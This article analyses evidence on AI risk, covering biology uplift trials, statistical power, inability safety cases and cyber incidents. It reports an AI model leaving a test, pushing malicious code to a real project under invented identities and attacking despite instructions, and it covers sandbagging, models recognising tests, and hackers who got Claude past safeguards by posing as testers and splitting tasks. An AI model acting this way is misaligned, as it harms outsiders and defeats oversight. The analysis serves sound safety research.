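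OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was larger, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the gain in accuracy as at most mild and not significant.

Whether the gain in accuracy was statistically significant depended on the threshold. A study that tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive when there is no effect. The common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten outcomes would be tested at 0.5%. OpenAI tightened its threshold for this reason, and critics objected that the gain would have been significant at 5%.

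The correction is standard practice, and makes sense when a drug company wants to prove that its product works. But it also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a particular effect at the 5% threshold has only a 50% chance at 0.5%. When a company is checking whether its product is dangerous, missing a real effect is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

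### The Active Site trial

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

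Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three core tasks together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who graded the work did not know who had used AI.

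Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

If 6.6% is the right success rate without AI, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 17% with AI. So the models of mid-2025 did not enable even a quarter of beginners to do this work in eight weeks, but the trial could not rule out that they doubled the success rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI.

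Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. With 75 people per group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because far fewer people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures), which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was as likely to double the odds as to have no effect. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so after a null result they should still have given it a 40% chance. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so starting from the same 50%, the probability of a tripling would have dropped to 22%. These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant. The group with AI did slightly worse, and using the actual counts lowers the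 probabilities to about 30% for a doubling and about 14% for a tripling.

### Signs of a modest gain

More people finished the individual tasks, so results on those tasks are more likely to reveal a small effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

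That gap just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was wider, 80% versus 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second result doesn't prove uplift, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks in this way. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would pass.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who reach a late step have usually completed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can persist through the later steps.

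The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated chance of at least some gain was about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was a factor of 1.32, even though the raw rates favoured the group without AI, because the model based it partly on results from the tasks that more people had finished.

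The best single reading of the trial is that AI helped modestly. AI may not have helped, or it may have more than doubled success, but the pooled estimate makes each less likely than a gain in between.

### How forecasters revised their estimates

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They asked 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

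If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. But the median forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of 2.25, which is below the upper end of the trial's interval, 2.62. So the trial is strong evidence that the forecasters overestimated what novices with AI could do, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated the difference AI makes.

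Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and estimated again the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A low-powered trial can therefore still be informative if people expected a big effect. The forecasters also seem to have applied the same standard to evidence of more risk and evidence of less. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. By Yudkowsky's rule, people who would find that result alarming should be somewhat reassured by its absence.

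The forecasters saw each other's predictions as well as the results, and those predictions may have caused some of the fall. Most of the original risk also remained. Someone who thought a 0.3% yearly chance of such an outbreak justified a precaution would probably think the same of 0.2%.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If the need for tacit knowledge fully explains the null result, better chatbots may not help beginners much.

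But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from the models was also to blame. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the step of choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer.

The notebooks show that only 29 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had a combination and a method that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Trouble with the hands-on work therefore seems to explain fewer of the failures than the original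 analysis suggested.

The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skills, because people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful at the bench. But the models' mistakes explain part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. The forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, which may be too low.

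Participants may also have used the models poorly. Everyone received four hours of training with AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that heavier use would not have helped, since those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The treatment changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before.

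### Larger gains on a computer

Tests done entirely on a computer have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, usually did one long task each, either with or without AI.

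Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI scored higher than they did on three of them. The experts may have done worse because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying rates at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. These rounded figures give a ratio closer to three and a half, and they mean that novices got most of the answers wrong even with AI. Other reasons for caution are that everyone knew whether they had AI, the first group had only ten members, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

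The interval in Zhang and colleagues' study begins almost exactly where the Active Site interval ends. AI may therefore help far more at a screen than at a laboratory bench, but Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different tests. A ratio depends heavily on the success rate without AI. In cell culture, 55% of people succeeded without AI, so that rate could not even have doubled, while a rate of 5% could easily triple.

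Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. Uplift could therefore grow even if the models don't improve, as people learn when to trust them.

Anthropic has also found gains in its own trials. Zhang and colleagues note that novices in the company's tests planned how to acquire biological weapons notably better with Claude 4, although such trials have typically had only eight to ten participants. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, biologists with doctorates scored almost twice as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Their plans still contained errors that would have caused the plans to fail.

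Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, though it held this view "with some uncertainty". The first judgement goes beyond what any published laboratory trial has shown. Someone who insists on a statistically significant result from a laboratory trial would have to reject it, and would be relying on a trial of models more than a year older than Mythos 5.1.

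### Amazon's double requirement

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom were Amazon employees, tested an unreleased model on planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 527 participants wrote plans for fictional attacks. Each kind of weapon had three groups of roughly 35 to 50 people. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Another never had AI, and the third had it from the start. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

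The researchers compared plans that people wrote with AI from the start to plans that people wrote without it. They also compared the revised plans to the same people's originals. They counted a result as "material uplift" only if at least one measure improved significantly in both comparisons after a Bonferroni correction, each time by at least 10% of the measure's scale.

Only the radiological plans met this rule. The biological plans improved least, although the experts rated the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted ones as at least equal to an expert's. AI helped people improve the operational side of existing chemical plans, but the study recorded no material uplift for chemical plans because they did not pass both comparisons.

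The rule makes a false "no uplift" fairly likely. Suppose the model's true effect on some measure is exactly 10% of the scale, just enough to matter by Amazon's definition. In any one comparison, the measured effect will fall short of 10% about half the time, however many people take part. If the two comparisons were independent, both would reach 10% only a quarter of the time, so the study would miss the effect on that measure three times out of four.

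The significance requirement can also cause a trial to miss a larger true effect. With a correction for ten tests, an 80% chance of detection in each comparison falls to 50%, and the chance of passing both falls to about 25%. The actual odds are somewhat better because the two comparisons share some first-day plans, so they tend to pass or fail together, and because a model that helps on several measures has several chances to pass.

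There is a reasonable case for requiring an improvement in both comparisons. Nobody in the study revised a plan without AI, so a better plan on the second day might only reflect the extra day's work, and the other comparison guards against crediting that improvement to AI. But an attacker needs only one kind of help, so requiring both could hide a real effect. Including a group that revised its plans without AI would have solved the problem without that risk.

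Amazon then trained the model against the radiological uses and added filters, and it reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging, but the rule easily misses real effects, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it.

### Showing that uplift is below a limit

An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that AI makes no difference, and a small trial rarely gives enough evidence to reject it, as Altman and Bland's examples showed. That assumption is a sensible starting point for testing a claim that AI helps, but a poor one if the claim is that AI doesn't help.

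To support a claim of safety, researchers can reverse the usual assumption of no effect. They choose a limit in advance, such as a doubling of the success rate, and assume that the true uplift is at least that large unless the whole confidence interval lies below the limit. A trial with too few people will then usually fail to establish safety, whereas an ordinary trial of that size would have produced a reassuring null result. Medical researchers call this design a non-inferiority trial, and American drug regulators have set similar numerical limits for some side effects.

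By this test, the Active Site trial can exclude a threefold uplift but not a twofold one, because its interval ends at 2.62. Excluding even a threefold uplift took a little luck. The table shows how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of excluding uplifts of various sizes, if AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without it.

| Uplift to exclude | People needed in each group |
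| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 185 |
| 2 times | 460 |
| 1.5 times | 1,360 |

A trial of an easier task would need far fewer people. If half of the participants succeeded without AI, about 33 per group would be enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate. This is one reason to test individual steps as well as the whole sequence, though success at a single step is a less direct measure of what an attacker could do.

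Amazon defined material uplift as 10% of the scale, so it could have used 10% as its limit. If the intervals for the biological plans all lay below 10%, that would be good evidence of no material uplift, but failing to meet the double requirement is not good evidence of this.

The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommend a threshold of 0.5% for new claims that AI causes some effect. They also advise researchers to focus on the size of the effect and its interval rather than on a yes-or-no verdict. This advice matters more with such a strict threshold, because more real effects will fail to meet it.

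Sceptics and advocates of precaution can both use the interval. Zhang and colleagues' result supports a claim of uplift on computer tasks, because the whole interval lies above 1. The Active Site interval supports neither the claim that AI improved success on the core tasks nor the claim that the improvement was less than double. Statistical methods, however, cannot determine which limit to choose. A government might tolerate a twofold uplift for a crime that harms a few people but not for one that could start a pandemic.

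### Who would attempt it, and under what conditions

Trials that test only novices may detect danger late. People with some expertise can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so AI may help them cause harm before it helps novices do so. The sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training. Novices still matter because there are so many more of them, and a small uplift spread over millions of people could add more attempts than a large one for a few thousand specialists.

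Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ a great deal in what they already know. To account for those differences, researchers could have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, then compare the two results. They would still have to decide what counts as success when the work is new.

The Active Site trial was also easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of them. Active Site adds that the virus in the trial is generally simpler to make than influenza. A novice who succeeded in the trial would still be far from making a dangerous virus, so the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% probably overstate how often similar people would succeed outside it.

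Those simplifications affect the success rates more clearly than the uplift. The trial left out planning a whole project and setting up a laboratory, and AI might be especially useful for those tasks or useless for both. The trial also barred participants from asking other people for help online. A real attacker could ask for such help, and might then gain less from a chatbot.

### Trials and release dates

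Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, has written about its practical lessons for METR, where he works. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the Active Site trial took eight weeks to run and more than a year of work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The results of any laboratory trial of this size will therefore be about models that companies have already surpassed.

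Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests of each new model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding people who can run one is a bigger obstacle than the money. He estimates that one leading set of biology test questions cost $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little.

Righetti also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters can take months to build. He considers the null result very informative and has lowered his estimate of the current risk, but his position differs from the argument that nobody should act until someone has measured harm.

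His proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that runs on a company's own computers, the company can tighten the filters or restrict access. It cannot do that with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

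## What does it show when a test finds no dangerous capability?

Laboratory trials take months, so a company deciding whether to release a new model relies mostly on capability evaluations. If the model fails to perform a dangerous task in one of these evaluations, the company may conclude that the model could not cause the feared harm. This is the same reasoning as inferring that a model is safe because no harmful incidents have been measured, except that the evidence comes from test runs.

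### The inability argument

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed that AI developers do the same. The simplest argument they described is the inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. For some harm H and an easier task T, it runs roughly like this:

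1. A model capable enough to cause H, or to help someone cause it, could also do T.
2. The testers got the model's best performance at T.
3. The model tried to succeed.
4. Nobody will soon add tools or training that make the model much better at T.
5. The model failed at T.
6. So the model cannot cause H or help someone cause it.

If a model cannot find an obvious flaw in a short program, it very probably cannot break into a well-defended network. But a model that can find the flaw may still be unable to break into the network, because finding the flaw is the easier task.

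### How the premises can fail

A test may find no dangerous capability because its task is a poor proxy for the harm. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that a model could speed up AI research a great deal before it could automate the work fully. A model can therefore fail a test of full automation and still add to the risk. METR also criticised a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, because the sample was small and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

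Line 2 concerns elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the testers' lack of skill. Mistakes in the test can also lower a score. In some of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, faulty instructions led the model to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no permitted solution. A model that stopped then would have looked less capable than it was.

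Line 3 fails if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the institute studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some of five models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which models had been trained this way. However, a little further training on a correct example of the task restored the models' full performance. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That uncertainty makes it harder to catch a dishonest model, but it matters much less for the inability argument, which needs only a good estimate of what the model can do. The experiment did not measure how often models sandbag without being trained to.

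Line 4 is a forecast. METR notes that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and by then the company has finished testing the model and released it. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore better evidence about what the model can do over the next month than over the next year.

### From "it cannot" to "we cannot rule it out"

The inability argument also works only if the model fails the test, and by early 2025 the best models had stopped failing many of the tests that companies relied on. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. A company cannot cite a saturated benchmark as proof that its model is incapable. But saturation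 does not show that the model is dangerous, and in the Active Site trial, models of that generation gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. The company's policy requires these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every previous model. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model had the ability. It added filters to block a narrow set of questions about such weapons, and it tightened security to make the model harder to steal.

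Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe. Casado wanted to depart from existing regulation only once people understood AI's marginal risks, which puts the burden on whoever says the model is dangerous. When tests are inconclusive, Anthropic's rule leads to new safeguards and Casado's does not. The tests cannot show which rule is better, because that depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how bad the harm would be.

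Tests of whether AI can do research have since run into the same problem. In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread complicated instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, and its results were roughly in line with the existing trend. That judgement is reasonable, but a clear failure on an easier task would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

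By August, Anthropic's own best tests of this kind had saturated too, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

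Evaluators who run out of hard tests sometimes argue from the absence of measured harm. METR listed "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources in a June 2026 progress report. When it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, part of its evidence was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence for a model on public sale, because many customers would be trying to automate their research and those who succeeded would find it hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence for a model that only its developer uses.

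### METR's review of the misalignment claim

If a model could cause serious harm, the case that it is safe has to rest on safeguards or on alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute calls finding out whether a model will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low in its August 2026 risk report, up from "very low" in its previous report. Three METR researchers assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate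 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The two verdicts are compatible, since a conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is poor. But METR's agreement rests largely on an inability argument, which will weaken as models improve. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have missed it, the company's reassuring findings should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

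Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts. It did cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors.

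### The attack on a real software project

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation and targeted a real open-source software project. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model submitted malicious code and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

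In nine of 43 runs, including this one, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in one of 35 runs.

The institute had made such behaviour easier by deliberately giving the models internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking, and by not telling the models to leave outsiders alone. The public cannot use the models in this form. But the institute does not attribute all of the behaviour to this set-up, since in some runs Mythos 5 went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

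Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security for this incident and for three others in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation goes further than the company's earlier letter to Congress, which called some of these incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and no sign of misaligned goals (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

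Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the model's notes to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they asked it about this directly, with the same notes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

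The researchers then added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

For test designers, the most useful finding is probably that Mythos 5's answers differed from its actions. A test that only asked whether such an attack was acceptable would have been easy to run and repeat, but Mythos 5 would often have passed it.

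The incident does not contradict METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, since the attack failed and one corrupted software project would have been far from a catastrophe. But the incident does support METR's decision to give little weight to alignment training. UK AISI had expected the models' training to prevent such attacks, so it had not thought it necessary to forbid them.

### Models that recognise tests

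A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

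Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated versions of the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's newer models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Ajeya Cotra argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that it is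 hard to know whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might not have attacked if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, partly because some models also state during real use that they are in a simulation.

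That advice is sound only if good results also count as some evidence of safety. Someone who treats an attack in a simulation as proof of danger and good behaviour there as proof of cunning is making the same mistake as Spee's witch-hunters. The zero for Opus 5.5 is somewhat reassuring, and would be more so if the model had shown no sign of suspecting a test.

GPT-5.5 also scored zero. When it did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score therefore reflects inability more than good behaviour, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. OpenAI's next two models in the study attacked in 7% and 32% of runs.

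### Ten thousand clean runs and a billion uses

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, the number of tests limits what they can show. Suppose a company runs a model 10,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, a rate just under that limit would produce about 300,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the company would need about three million runs without a failure, and a billion uses could still include about 1,000 failures.

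These are upper limits, and the real number could be zero. Most failures might also be harmless, or a filter or a person might stop them, as the maintainer did in July. Testing 10,000 runs may be plenty for a harm that is bad only in large numbers, such as rude replies, but it is far too few for a harm that would be serious even if it happened only once.

A small number of runs can miss even fairly common behaviour. The attack on the software project happened in one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. If the model makes such an attack once in 43 attempts on average, an institute that stopped after ten runs would have had a 79% chance of missing it.

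The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this matters. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After a fourth came to light, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four break-ins in that set is one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger set includes many runs in which the model had little chance to break into anything. Which rate is relevant depends on how often people will give the model such a chance.

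The first search had also missed a whole set of transcripts, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic's larger search did find all four known incidents again. If it caught only half of such incidents, it would have found all four just one time in 16, so its detection rate was probably higher. But even at a rate of 70%, it would have found all four about a quarter of the time, so it could have missed a few more break-ins.

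### What good testing can establish

A test that finds no dangerous ability is still evidence that the model lacks one. If a team has an 80% chance of finding such an ability when it exists, a clean result lowers a 50% estimate that the model has it to 17%, just as a null result does in a trial with 80% power. If three such teams test the model independently and all find nothing, the estimate falls below 1%. People who were worried about the model should be much less worried after such tests.

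The gain depends on the tests being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three teams would miss a dangerous model's ability, perhaps because the model recognises tests or because the teams share a weak method. Three clean results would then leave the chance of danger at about 10%, and further tests of the same sort would hardly lower it. At that point, better elicitation or testers who use different methods would help more than extra runs.

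Outside tests of a model often depend partly on its developer. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, it had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. Any flaw in those benchmarks would probably have affected METR's assessment too. Anthropic could also edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

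Researchers can also measure how good their tests are, which is rarely possible with harms in the outside world. In the sandbagging experiment, one team knew which models were hiding something, so it could count how many the other team missed. If a company planted 20 known faults in some of its models and testers caught 19, it could estimate that its tests detect about 95% of faults of that kind.

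UK AISI's experience in July also supports testing. People learned about Mythos 5's behaviour because the institute gave it difficult tasks and real freedom, then read what it did. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the institute's security staff noticed the problem only when unusual traffic left its systems, three days after the behaviour began. The institute has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test.

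## What happened in cybersecurity as AI models improved?

AI companies have published reports on how hackers use their models since February 2024, so cybersecurity is a good field for checking how long a reassuring finding stays true. People who argue about AI and cybersecurity often mix up three quantities: what models can do in tests, how much attackers use them, and how much extra loss results. Any of these can rise without the others. A model may become excellent at breaking into software while thieves go on using stolen passwords because those still work. Or every fraudster may start writing emails with a chatbot and catch no more victims than before.

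### The reassurances of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published joint findings on five groups of hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming before OpenAI closed their accounts. A Russian military group asked about satellites and radar, and an Iranian group wanted phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

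OpenAI and Microsoft offered reassurance about the models' abilities, attackers' use of them, and the resulting harm. OpenAI cited earlier tests with outside experts, who had found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public tools that use no AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers and reported no "particularly novel or unique" techniques so far. Microsoft had also found no "significant attacks" involving the language models it monitored closely.

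The finding about ability was the best supported, because testers had looked for dangerous skills. The other two findings depended on what the companies could see. The companies' search began with computers and accounts that Microsoft had already linked to known groups, so it could have missed a group Microsoft had never heard of, or anyone running an open-weight model privately. Both companies qualified their claims with phrases such as "not yet" and "current models".

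OpenAI was still giving similar assurances in October 2025. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineers, told reporters that every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected more attackers to use AI to write malicious code. Anthropic had already found a more serious case by then.

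### A largely automated espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. It disclosed the operation two months later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few.

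The hackers chose the targets. Software they had written then split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. To get Claude to cooperate, the hackers said they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

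Some security researchers doubted this. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces outsiders would need to check its account. He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up.

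Anthropic had conceded in its report that the hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software around Claude, which people had done. But he estimated that without Claude, the operation would have taken a team of about ten.

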